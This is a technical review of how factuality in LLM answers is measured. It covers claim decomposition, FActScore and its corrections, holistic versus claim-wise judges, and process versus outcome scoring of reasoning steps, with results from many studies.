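In 2024, Llama-2-13B-chat, an open model from Meta, wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that gave 1936 as the year of birth and 1970 as the year of death. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football coach of the same name. The text does not indicate that it describes two men. But Wikipedia supports each of its claims for one man or the other, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

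In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) showed that a paragraph made up of factual claims isn't always factual. They collected 500 names that are each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). For each name, a search program retrieved five Wikipedia passages, and language models wrote a biography from them.

Their correction, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader with no outside knowledge would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the whole group against that page alone. All the claims about Dick Hanley form one group, so they are checked against either the swimmer's page or the coach's, but not both. The correction doesn't penalize a biography that makes clear it describes two people, because the claims about each person form a separate group.

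Three annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models. The last column shows the corrected score when GPT-3.5 models replaced the annotators.

| Model | FActScore, by people | D-FActScore, by people | D-FActScore, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 86.4% |
| Tulu-2-13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 88.5% |

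The correction reversed the order of the two weaker models. Llama copied more from the retrieved passages, which helped its FActScore, but was worse at keeping namesakes apart. Its biographies each seemed to describe one person but drew on an average of 1.7. The automatic version ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did, and its scores for individual biographies correlated with theirs at 0.75. However, it missed part of the problem and scored Llama eight points too high.

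Chiang and Lee point out that their method can't catch other bad combinations of true claims, such as two facts joined by a false "because". Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain and Tokyo has about 14 million people, but the first fact doesn't cause the second.

### Putting the context back

Decontextualization, which rewrites each claim to make sense alone, can restore some of the lost context before anyone checks the claims. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) argue that atomic claims can be too small and set two criteria for a better unit. Decontextuality requires a claim to mean the same on its own as it did in the answer. Minimality limits how much a rewriter may add. Among rewrites that meet the first criterion, the best is the one that the most documents would fully support.

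Their example is Ann Jansson, a name shared by more than one athlete. The claim "Ann Jansson won a medal" is ambiguous, but adding "the Swedish footballer" identifies her. Adding her date of birth and club would also identify her, but then a document that confirms the medal without mentioning her birthday would no longer support the claim. To produce such "molecular facts", GPT-4 Turbo first identified the subject of a claim and judged from its own knowledge whether other people had that name. If so, it added a distinguishing detail, such as a profession, to the claim.

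Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims from the same-name biographies. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page. The last two columns come from 25 rewritten claims per method, which they examined by hand.

| Form of the claim | Average length | Correct verdicts | Correct on unsupported claims | Still ambiguous | Too much added |
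|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 7.6 words | 68.7% | 22.4% | – | – |
| Rewritten with SAFE's prompt | 9.9 words | 73.4% | 31.9% | 76% | 0% |
| Rewritten with a simple prompt | 15.6 words | 76.2% | 33.6% | 28% | 56% |
| Molecular | 15.0 words | 74.7% | 38.8% | 24% | 24% |

Every kind of rewriting improved accuracy. Molecular facts did best on unsupported claims, though the checker still got most of those wrong. The simple prompt had the highest overall accuracy but added too much to more than half the claims.

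Adding too much detail to a claim makes errors harder to locate. Suppose "The album was released in 2018" becomes "The compilation album *Blackpink in Your Area* was released in 2018". If the evidence confirms the year but not that the album is a compilation, the longer claim fails, and a developer may wrongly conclude that the date was the problem. To measure this risk, Gunjal and Durrett had a model write evidence that supported a claim's core but not an added detail. After checking the results by hand, they found that unnecessary details could cause this confusion in 1.7% of claims with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% with the simple one. For answers with 30 claims each, that would be about one claim in every two answers with SAFE's prompt and about three claims per answer with the simple one.

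*TriQua* is designed to keep a claim's context and still show which part is wrong. It would record "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" as a core statement (France has a population of 64.5 million) with two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. The verifier sees all three together and marks which of them is wrong. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores two out of three, whereas it scores zero under VeriScore, an earlier method that puts everything into one claim.

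For 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's estimate of the share of supported claims differed from the human figure by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on which of five models ran it. VeriScore was off by 8.7 to 9.0 points. When TriQua counted each statement and its qualifiers as one unit, its error rose to 9.2–10.1 points. But the human figure was also a share of atomic claims, so the comparison favors methods that count small units, and it can't show whether a biography would mislead a reader.

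A splitter that retains context in its claims also has more chances to add context that the original text doesn't contain. On long answers about varied subjects, an LLM judge found that 98.0% of VeriScore's claims could stand alone, compared with 95.4% of TriQua's. But the original text supported only 97.0% of VeriScore's claims, compared with 98.5% of TriQua's, and a manual check suggested that VeriScore sometimes added such context.

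Partial credit can also give dangerous answers too high a score. In "You can take ibuprofen for pain if you are on warfarin," the first part is true, but the qualifier makes the advice dangerous. Two out of three is a fair score for a population figure with the wrong year, but one out of two is far too generous for the ibuprofen advice.

### Trivial errors and vital ones

The opposite failure occurs when an answer is sound as a whole but contains a false claim that hardly matters. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells the patient on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen and ask a pharmacist about alternatives, but also says that ibuprofen first went on sale in 1979 instead of 1969. If the other nine claims are true, the answer scores 90% when the claim grades are averaged and fails under a rule that every claim must be true. A dangerous answer, with nine true claims and a false assurance that the two drugs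 don't interact, gets the same results because both rules depend only on how many claims are false, not which ones.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) measured how little an error in an answer's key information can lower its FActScore. GPT-4o answered 6,733 questions and then falsified the most important information in each answer. In an answer about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, for instance, it changed Apache to Sioux and left the rest alone. On questions with a single correct answer, the average FActScore fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. Deleting the key information instead gave an average of 82.8%, because FActScore doesn't penalize omissions.

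GPT-4o then labeled each claim's importance to the question as vital, okay or less important. The share of vital claims with support fell from 72.8% to 48.7% when the key information was false. A stricter version, which flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support, caught 89.5% of the falsified answers but also flagged 45.0% of the unaltered ones, some of which may have contained real errors. The labels helped less on open-ended requests such as biographies, because it is often unclear which facts are vital.

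Most of the claims in a typical answer are supporting material. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,913 claims from chatbot answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly. All six models tested as fact-checkers were less accurate on these direct answers than on the supplementary claims, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points, although the gap was statistically significant for only three. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was the most accurate overall, at 74.6%, but its accuracy on the direct answers was only 67.0%. So an unweighted average mostly reflects claims that matter less, and the checkers make mistakes more often on the direct answers, where mistakes do more harm.

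Strict rules can reject good claims as well as good answers. On a set of short claims that came with their evidence, *TriQua* split each claim, checked the parts and rejected the claim if any part failed. Asking the same model about the whole claim worked slightly better with the largest model (an F1 score of 86.2 against 85.9) and clearly better with a smaller one (87.6 against 83.5). F1 balances false alarms against misses. TriQua did worse mainly because it rejected more claims that the evidence supported. In a review of 50 errors by the smaller model, most came from excessive strictness or from faulty and ambiguous labels in the test set.

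### Does reading the whole answer help?

A holistic judge has access to the order, links and emphasis, but it may not use them. The judges may have done poorly on MontageLie partly because the prompt was about consistency in general and didn't include an instruction to compare the order of events.

Even a weak model can work as a grader if the question is narrower. In the study of same-name biographies, GPT-3.5 read the whole paragraph and grouped the claims by the person they seemed to describe. For each of the three models, the average number of people it found was within 0.1 of the annotators' figure. GPT-3.5 only had to judge how many people a reader would think the paragraph was about, not whether the paragraph was misleading, and the program worked out the rest.

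The surrounding text can also make a judge more likely to accept unsupported claims. Niwa and colleagues gave their checkers a claim and the passage that settled it, then added the original question and the full answer. They instructed the checkers to judge only the target claim and to use the rest to work out what its words referred to. LLM-jp-4, an open Japanese model, labelled 54% of claims as supported without the question and answer, and 93% with them. The three other open models were also biased in this direction, apparently because they treated the answer as evidence for its own claims. The commercial models changed much less. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-5.1's score fell from 0.78 to 0.71 and Sonnet 5's from 0.76 to 0.75.

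This test asked for verdicts on single claims, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5.1 or Sonnet 5 would detect a text that misleads as a whole. The models that judged whole texts on MontageLie were much weaker. Overall, the results favour asking a judge specific questions about how the claims fit together over asking only for a general verdict.

Chan and colleagues propose a more general version of this idea, which they call claim expansion. An LLM would list the conclusions that readers are likely to draw from a statement, and a checker would test each one. For the sentence about John and Marilyn, the list would include "the fight came before the decision". A premise-wise grader could then check implications that the statement leaves unstated. Chan and colleagues do not test the proposal, and they acknowledge that the LLM might invent implications that no reader would draw. They would score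 a statement by the share of its implications that are true, which, like any plain average, can hide one dangerous falsehood.

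## Which kind of grading labels factual answers more accurately?

To test which grading method is more accurate, researchers need a correct label for every answer, and the standard they use to assign those labels can reverse the result. Zhang gave the same LLM judges the same answers with four different sets of instructions. The set that did best under a strict standard of completeness came last when Zhang relabelled a small sample by a looser standard.

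### Four designs for one task

Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct candidate that left out part of the reference was only partially supported. The four designs told the judge to split the candidate (candidate-side), split the reference (reference-side), split both (bidirectional), or apply a holistic rubric without splitting either.

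These designs are looser than a pipeline such as FActScore, because the judge does all the work in one request and chooses the label itself, with no program to combine the verdicts on claims. The prompts also put the label before the list of claims, so a judge that follows this order and doesn't reason beforehand chooses the label before it writes down any claims.

Zhang built 400 test rows from each of three sets of questions, with two rows per question. One row's answer is copied word for word from the reference and labelled supported. The other answer varies by set. For TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, it is usually one of those misconceptions, labelled unsupported. For ASQA, whose ambiguous questions have an answer for each reading, it covers only the first half of those answers. For QAMPARI, whose questions have lists as answers, it gives half the list. Zhang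 labelled both kinds of half answer partially supported, although everything in them may be true.

| Test set | Judge | Candidate-side | Holistic rubric | Reference-side | Bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Opus-4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| ASQA | Sonnet-4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | – | – |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| ASQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |
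| QAMPARI | Opus-4.6 | 97.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| QAMPARI | Sonnet-4.6 | 96.3% | 99.5% | – | – |
| QAMPARI | GPT-4.1 | 92.8% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| QAMPARI | Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Opus-4.6 | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Sonnet-4.6 | 97.5% | 94.5% | – | – |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 96.8% |

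On ASQA, the holistic rubric beat candidate-side decomposition by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points, and reference-side decomposition beat the rubric by 12.5 to 21.3 points. These figures understate the differences because half the rows are copies of the reference, which every design accepted at least 94% of the time. A judge that labeled everything supported would score 50%. On the half answers alone, GPT-4.1 labeled 16% incomplete when it split the answer, 46.5% when it used the rubric and 87% when it split the reference.

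One ASQA question is when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference says construction began on 28 July 1923 and work on the arch began in October 1928. The half answer gives only the 1923 date. When Opus-4.6 split this answer into claims, it found the single claim in the reference and labeled the answer supported. It detected that the arch date was missing both when it used the rubric and when it split the reference into claims.

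On TruthfulQA, candidate-side decomposition did at least as well as the rubric for all four judges, and clearly better for two. The two designs differed on 12 questions for Gemini Flash Lite and 12 for Sonnet-4.6, and candidate-side decomposition did better on all of them. One question is which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference answer is that it depends on the country, and the answer under test is the right. Opus-4.6 labeled this answer unsupported when it split either the answer or the reference into claims, but partially supported when it used the rubric. Zhang hypothesizes that going claim by claim helps a judge find contradictions, though not omissions.

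Bidirectional decomposition did worse on ASQA than splitting the reference alone, though it might be expected to combine these strengths. It was also the most expensive design on every set. Providers charge by the token (a word or part of a word), and the next table shows the average number of tokens that Opus-4.6 read and wrote per answer.

| Test set | Candidate-side | Holistic rubric | Reference-side | Bidirectional |
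|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 336 | 365 | 327 | 431 |
| ASQA | 570 | 493 | 631 | 852 |
| QAMPARI | 803 | 511 | 862 | 1,258 |

For the three judges tested with both methods, splitting the ASQA references used 28–29% more tokens than the rubric, a modest increase for the extra accuracy. On QAMPARI, splitting used 63–69% more tokens and barely improved accuracy, because the rubric was already right more than 99% of the time.

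### Does the splitting itself cause the gap?

The candidate-side judges may have missed omissions because their main prompt, unlike the rubric, doesn't mention completeness. To test this, Zhang tried a version of the prompt with "factual accuracy and completeness" as the criterion on 50 ASQA rows. Opus-4.6 still scored 78%, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the rubric. Allowing longer outputs didn't close the gap either.

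Another of Zhang's checks suggests that much of the gap comes from the form the judge fills in. The rubric's form has a field for unsupported or missing points, while the candidate-side form has fields only for claims the answer makes. Zhang kept the rubric and the instruction not to split the answer, but swapped in the candidate-side fields. On the same 50 rows, accuracy fell from 88% to 80% for Opus-4.6 and from 72% to 62% for GPT-4.1. Candidate-side decomposition scored 78% and 58%, so most of the gap appeared without any request to split the answer. Fifty rows are too few to be sure, but a developer who wants claim-by-claim verdicts could easily try adding a field for missing points.

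### A looser standard reverses the order

Zhang also labelled 60 rows by hand for factual correctness. These labels matched the constructed ones on 51 rows, including all those from TruthfulQA and QAMPARI. The other nine rows were among the sample's ten ASQA half answers, and Zhang considered all nine supported. One of those nine answers correctly dates the ratification of the 13th Amendment to December 6, 1865, which is all the question asked. Its constructed label is "partially supported" because the reference also covers the amendment's passage earlier that year.

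The table shows how many of the 60 rows each judge got right under the two standards.

| Judge | Standard | Candidate-side | Holistic rubric | Reference-side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-4.6 | Constructed labels | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| Opus-4.6 | Zhang's labels | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Constructed labels | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | Zhang's labels | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Constructed labels | 48 | 50 | 55 |
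| Gemini Flash Lite | Zhang's labels | 55 | 53 | 52 |

The order reverses for every judge, and the rubric comes second under both standards. Under the looser standard, a judge that is good at spotting omissions is marked wrong for flagging them. Candidate-side decomposition and the rubric differ by only one or two rows, and the labels come from one person who may have known the judges' verdicts, so the sample can't show which design most people would agree with. Still, the study can't be read as a plain win for holistic grading.

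Another weakness of the constructed labels is that real chatbots rarely copy a reference or stop exactly halfway through it. To get more natural answers, Zhang had Opus-4.6 and Sonnet-4.6 answer 50 ASQA questions each, labelled the full answers supported, and cut them short to make partial ones. Each judge agreed with these labels more often when it used the rubric than when it split the answer. GPT-4.1 agreed on 113 of 200 rows with the rubric and 76 when splitting. When the judges split the reference, they accepted only 19% to 36% of the full answers. The labels are too noisy to rank the designs, since nobody checked that the full answers covered the reference, and 25 of the 100 "partial" answers had lost nothing when cut. Still, splitting the reference can evidently make judges reject many ordinary answers if the reference contains more than the user asked for.

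For the patient on warfarin, a reference might say to avoid ibuprofen, explain the risk of bleeding and suggest asking a pharmacist. A reference-side judge would mark down "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin", which is incomplete but safe. A candidate-side judge might approve every claim in an answer that gives the normal dose of ibuprofen and never mentions warfarin, even though that answer is dangerous. A developer has to decide which points an answer shouldn't omit before choosing whether to split the reference or the answer, and should put only those points in the reference.

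### Better checkers often gain less from splitting

Zhang's judges had a short reference answer to compare with. In earlier studies, a checker instead decided whether source documents supported a text that people had already labelled. *MiniCheck* (2024) combined ten datasets of this kind, mostly sentences written by language models. Each checker first judged whole sentences. The researchers then split the sentences, usually into two to four facts, and counted a sentence as supported only if the checker accepted every fact. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences, so guessing gives 50%.

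| Checker | Whole sentences | Split sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 75.6% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | 69.1% |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 64.6% |
| SummaC-CV | 62.1% | 58.8% |

Splitting claims did not consistently improve accuracy, and it raised the cost of running GPT-4 on the test set from $107 to $212. The researchers advised against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy. They acknowledged that a checker may still need to split claims when it has to search for evidence, because their datasets already supplied the evidence.

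In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tried to explain why some studies found gains from splitting and others found losses. They paired several splitting methods with several checkers and compared each pair with the same checker on the unsplit text. The table again gives balanced accuracy. VeriScore's method extracts only claims that a checker could verify, and FActScore's produces the smallest pieces.

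| Texts | Checker | Unsplit | VeriScore's method | WiCE's method | FActScore's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On the Wikipedia claims, two of the three methods helped the weak checker slightly, and all three hurt the strong one. On the ChatGPT answers, the method that split most finely did worst with both checkers. Some results depend on the measure. For example, VeriScore's method raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy by two points but lowered its F1 score by about the same amount.

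Hu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula for the change in accuracy that splitting brings:

$$\Delta = A(k_d)\,(1 - E) \;-\; A(k_o)\,(1 - e_r)$$

Here $A(k)$ is the checker's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$. The original text has complexity $k_o$, and the claims split from it have a lower complexity, $k_d$. A single search for evidence goes wrong with probability $e_r$. Splitting requires a search for every claim and can also distort the claims. $E$ is the probability that a bad search or a distorted claim makes the result wrong.

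Suppose $e_r$ is 5% and $E$ is 15%. A weak checker that is right about 60% of whole texts and 80% of single claims becomes more accurate when the text is split into claims, because 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% is more than 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%. A strong checker that is right about 88% of whole texts and 92% of single claims becomes less accurate, because 0.92 × 0.85 = 78% is less than 0.88 × 0.95 = 84%. Hu and colleagues did not measure the two error rates separately, so the formula explains their results but does not predict the outcome for a new checker.

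To test the role of length, they assembled 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat's answers and had GPT-4o split each into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For texts of five sentences, it rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with three or four claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine. The best number of claims was generally no larger than the number of sentences.

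In another test, they lengthened the Wikipedia claims by adding the sentences that came before them, and splitting no longer hurt MiniCheck. This is weaker evidence, because they kept the original labels even though the added sentences might lack support. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy on the unsplit texts fell from 80.0% to 55.5%, but some of the verdicts newly counted as errors may have been correct.

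Bad splits caused part of the loss. FActScore's method tended to break simple facts into redundant pieces, while VeriScore's tended to leave out context. When Hu and colleagues had a model check its own splits for these faults and redo them, the balanced accuracy of GPT-4o-mini with FActScore's method rose from 57.9% to 67.0% on the ChatGPT answers, slightly better than with no splitting.

Newer splitters may need less repair. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a checker for long answers to veterinary questions, examined 120 randomly chosen passages and found problems in the splitting of 11. Most were minor, such as a slight shift in meaning, and correcting them changed the scores by an average of 0.006 across all 120 passages. The paper measured only the size of the change, so it is unclear whether the corrections made the scores more accurate.

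The rule that weak checkers gain the most from splitting has exceptions. SummaC-CV, the weakest checker in the *MiniCheck* table, lost the most accuracy. The smaller model also lost more than the larger one in the TriQua experiment on short claims. Both tests rejected a text if any part failed, so a checker that often rejects true claims would reject many sound texts. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently, it will reject 19% of sound sentences that contain four claims.

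### Claims need their own evidence

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, investigated whether the evidence was the cause of the mixed results. They collected 399 complicated rumours posted on Twitter during five news events and split them into 1,169 claims. Annotators judged each claim and marked the sentences in news articles that settled it. Qwen3-14B, an open model, then judged whether each rumour as a whole was true or false. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "true" and "false".

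| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all its evidence | 56.4% |
| Claims, with all the evidence repeated for each | 58.1% |
| Claims, each with its own evidence | 54.9% |
| Claims, all the evidence repeated, and the annotators' verdict on each claim | 58.7% |
| Claims, each with its own evidence and the annotators' verdict | 62.7% |
| Claims, each with its own evidence and Qwen's verdict | 59.6% |
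| Claims, all the evidence repeated, and Qwen's verdict on each claim | 43.4% |

The model scored highest when people had already found the right evidence for every claim and judged each claim correctly. It then only had to combine the verdicts, but it still got many rumours wrong. When it had the evidence but no verdicts, splitting the rumour into claims scored slightly worse than leaving it whole. Adding Qwen's own verdicts raised the score a little when each claim had its own evidence and lowered it a lot when it didn't. The two rows with Qwen's verdicts appear to come from a smaller set of rumours, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

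Akhter and colleagues also tested splitting on two existing sets of claims that lacked hand-picked evidence. On MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, macro-F1 fell from 75.5% to 68.8%. On COVID-Fact it fell from 73.7% to 72.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The kind of mistake a checker makes on single claims also matters. Akhter and colleagues trained a small network that judged claims less accurately than Qwen (macro-F1 of 45.8% against 56.9%). But when each claim had its own evidence, the network's verdicts led to almost the same result for whole rumours (58.4% against 59.6%). The network answered "unverified" more often, and a missing verdict distorted the final judgment less than a wrong one. Its results varied widely from run to run, so the near-tie may not be reliable.

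### Training the splitter to suit the checker

If the best claim size depends on the checker, a developer could train a splitter to find it. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B, given retrieved passages, was most confident about claims containing one piece of information, while a version of the T5 model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims containing four.

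Their method, called dynamic decomposition, trains a small network to decide for each claim whether to split it further. The network earns a reward when the checker becomes more confident. Confidence is the gap between the probabilities the checker assigns to "true" and "false". Lu and colleagues used confidence because nobody had labelled the new claims, and because confidence rose and fell with accuracy in their earlier tests.

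Lu and colleagues compared the trained splitter with four fixed methods on texts containing two or four pieces of information. On Perplexity AI text, the splitter raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points. On ChatGPT text, confidence also rose, but accuracy in the published figures was about 11 points below the four methods' average. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the ChatGPT texts being harder to check.

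The figures also suggest a simpler explanation. On texts with four pieces of information, several of the fixed methods have identical accuracy, 83.5% for ChatGPT and 39.2% for Perplexity AI, as they would if the checker rejected every text. A splitter that leads the checker to accept more texts would then raise accuracy where most texts are true and lower it where most are false. Magomere and colleagues later found a similar leaning toward accepting answers when they ran dynamic decomposition on Bing Chat's output. The method recognized 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones.

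Magomere and colleagues trained the splitting model itself. They first taught a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate splits by a model fifty times larger, then rewarded it for correct formatting, for claims that led the checker to a verdict close to the true label, and for claims that met a quality checklist applied by an LLM judge. Across six test settings, the trained model's average macro-F1 was 71.8%, compared with 69.8% for VeriScore's prompt, 65.9% for dynamic decomposition and 65.5% for FActScore's prompt. The same model scored 69.2% before training, and the larger model it imitated scored 71.1%.

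Without the checklist, the model was rewarded only for the checker's verdicts and formatting, and it learned to produce fewer, larger claims. These suited the biographies it had trained on, but its macro-F1 on ChatGPT's answers to general questions fell from 68.6% to 64.9% or lower.

Both studies compare splitters only with other splitters, so neither shows that splitting is better than grading the text whole. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* does include a whole-text comparison. Its method, HallDetect, has a small language model extract the claims from a summary. A classifier then compares each claim with up to 31 sections of the source article, ranging from the whole article down to a sixteenth of it. The score of a claim $c$ is

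$$\max_{k} P(\text{supports} \mid k, c) \;-\; \max_{k} P(\text{contradicts} \mid k, c)$$

where $k$ runs over the sections. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the summary.

On news summaries that people had labelled, the same classifier caught 51.7% of the unfaithful summaries when it graded whole texts, and 83.3% of its flags were right. HallDetect caught 96% to 100%, depending on which language model extracted the claims, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were right. Its F1 was still higher, at 0.73 to 0.77 against 0.64. Catching more errors but raising more false alarms would suit drug advice that a pharmacist reviews before a patient sees it, but not a service that blocks every flagged answer.

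The comparison can't isolate the effect of splitting the answer into claims, because HallDetect also divided the source into sections and the whole-text method did not. Checking several claims against 31 sections also gives the classifier many more chances to flag a contradiction that isn't there. The language models were compressed versions of small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how well a strong current judge would grade the whole text.

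### Little evidence on long answers

Most of these tests used texts much shorter than a typical chatbot answer. Hu and colleagues compared splitting with no splitting on only 184 ChatGPT answers, which average 67 tokens, or a few sentences. Zhang's answers are mostly short too, and the rumours Akhter and colleagues studied are social media posts.

Bing Chat's answers are longer, at about 350 tokens, and people have labelled their claims. Magomere and colleagues reported balanced accuracies from 50.2% to 56.3% on these answers for eight splitters, including their own. Guessing gives 50%. Their trained splitter scored 55.5%, slightly below the same model before training. Splitting combined with these checkers barely distinguished sound long answers from unsound ones, whatever its advantages on single sentences.

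The aggregation rule may be partly responsible. Hu and colleagues labelled a Bing Chat answer unsupported if annotators had refuted any claim in it. But they graded answers, as did Magomere and colleagues, by taking the harmonic mean of the checker's scores for the claims and accepting the answer if the mean was above 0.5. The harmonic mean of $n$ scores is $n$ divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so a very low score pulls it down sharply, but less so as the number of claims grows. If nine claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the mean is 0.34 and the answer fails. The trained splitter produced about 30 claims per Bing Chat answer. With 29 claims at 0.95 and one at 0.05, the mean is 0.59 and the answer passes, although its label would be "unsupported".

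The labels also favour premise-wise grading in one respect, because they come from verdicts on single claims. An answer whose claims are all true counts as supported even if the claims are misleading together. A holistic judge that rejected the answer as misleading would be marked wrong.

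## What if a correct conclusion rests on faulty steps?

A chatbot can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, so a grader that checks the steps may disagree with one that checks the answer. Suppose a parent asks how much ibuprofen syrup to give a 20-kilogram child. The dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram, and each millilitre of syrup contains 20 milligrams. The child needs 20 × 10 = 200 milligrams, which is 200 ÷ 20 = 10 millilitres. The chatbot would also get 10 millilitres if it miscalculated the dose as 400 milligrams and misread the syrup's strength as 40 milligrams per millilitre, because the two errors cancel.

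| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps | 20 × 10 = 200 mg; 200 ÷ 20 = 10 ml | 20 × 10 = 200 mg; "the answer is 200" |
| Faulty steps | 20 × 10 = 400 mg; 400 ÷ 40 = 10 ml | 20 × 10 = 400 mg; 400 ÷ 20 = 20 ml |

A grader that checks only the answer passes both solutions in the left column, and one that checks only the steps passes both in the top row. Sound steps seldom end in a wrong answer, because if a solution starts from true facts, makes no mistakes and answers the question asked, its answer must be right. Here the chatbot didn't answer the question asked, since it gave milligrams when the parent wanted millilitres. Faulty steps can produce either a wrong answer or the right one.

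As with a panel that is right by luck, the faulty steps do no harm if the parent uses only the answer. But a parent who buys tablets instead and takes the dose from the working would give the child 400 milligrams, twice the right dose.

### Scoring the answer or the steps

Developers can turn either check into a number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formulas, which in simplified notation are

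$$R_{\text{out}} = \mathbf{1}[\text{the final answer is correct}], \qquad R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $r_t$ is the score of step $t$, given the problem and the steps so far. Outcome-level scoring is cheap when a program can check the answer, but it doesn't show which step went wrong. Step-level scoring does, but someone or something has to judge every step.

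Two early studies compared the methods on models far weaker than today's. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained one DeepMind model to reach correct answers to school arithmetic problems and another to imitate worked solutions written by people. The first model answered 23.5% of the problems wrong and the second 22.3%, so they would have looked about equal if graded on answers alone. People then checked the steps behind 200 correct answers from each model and found faulty steps in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's. These rates are rough because the checkers often disagreed. They fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if only errors that both checkers found are counted.

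The rate fell to 3.5% when a step scorer chose among 96 solutions from the second model. A step scorer, usually called a process reward model, is trained to predict whether each step is correct. An outcome scorer, trained only on whether the final answers were right, did nearly as well at 4.4%. Its predictions matched people's verdicts on steps better than they matched the answer labels it was trained on, though Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be specific to their set of problems.

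Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved to harder competition problems and collected about 800,000 human verdicts on individual steps. Labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution. For each of 500 test problems, a version of GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions and the step scorer picked one. Its pick had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions per question, the step scorer's pick was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome scorer and 61.3% for a majority vote.

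The two scorers were trained on different solutions, so the OpenAI team repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical training solutions. Step-level training did better again. The test still checked only final answers, so it showed that judging steps helps to find right answers but did not measure how many of the chosen solutions contained faulty steps.

### Combining the step scores

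To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores. Suppose solution A has ten steps that each score 0.95, and solution B has three steps that score 0.98, 0.80 and 0.97.

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Better solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.80 | A |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.76 | B |
| Last step's score | 0.95 | 0.97 | B |
| Sum | 9.5 | 2.75 | A |

The minimum compares the weakest steps. The product is the chance that every step is right, provided each score is the chance that the step is right when the earlier ones are. It favours B only because A has more steps. If A's ten steps were written as two that each scored 0.95, its product would be 0.90 and A would win. The sum instead favours long solutions. The last step's score reflects B's doubtful second step only if the scorer considered that step when scoring the last one.

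Lightman and colleagues used the product, although the choice hardly mattered in their test. The minimum gave 77.6% right answers instead of 78.2%.

The choice matters more when the scores measure something other than whether each step is correct. Human verdicts on steps are expensive, so many developers label steps automatically. They have another model finish the solution several times from a given step, and they label the step good if any attempt reaches the right answer. The label therefore reflects the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, which can be good even when the step is false. In the syrup example, a model that continues from "400 mg" might misread the strength and reach 10 millilitres, so the false step would count as correct.

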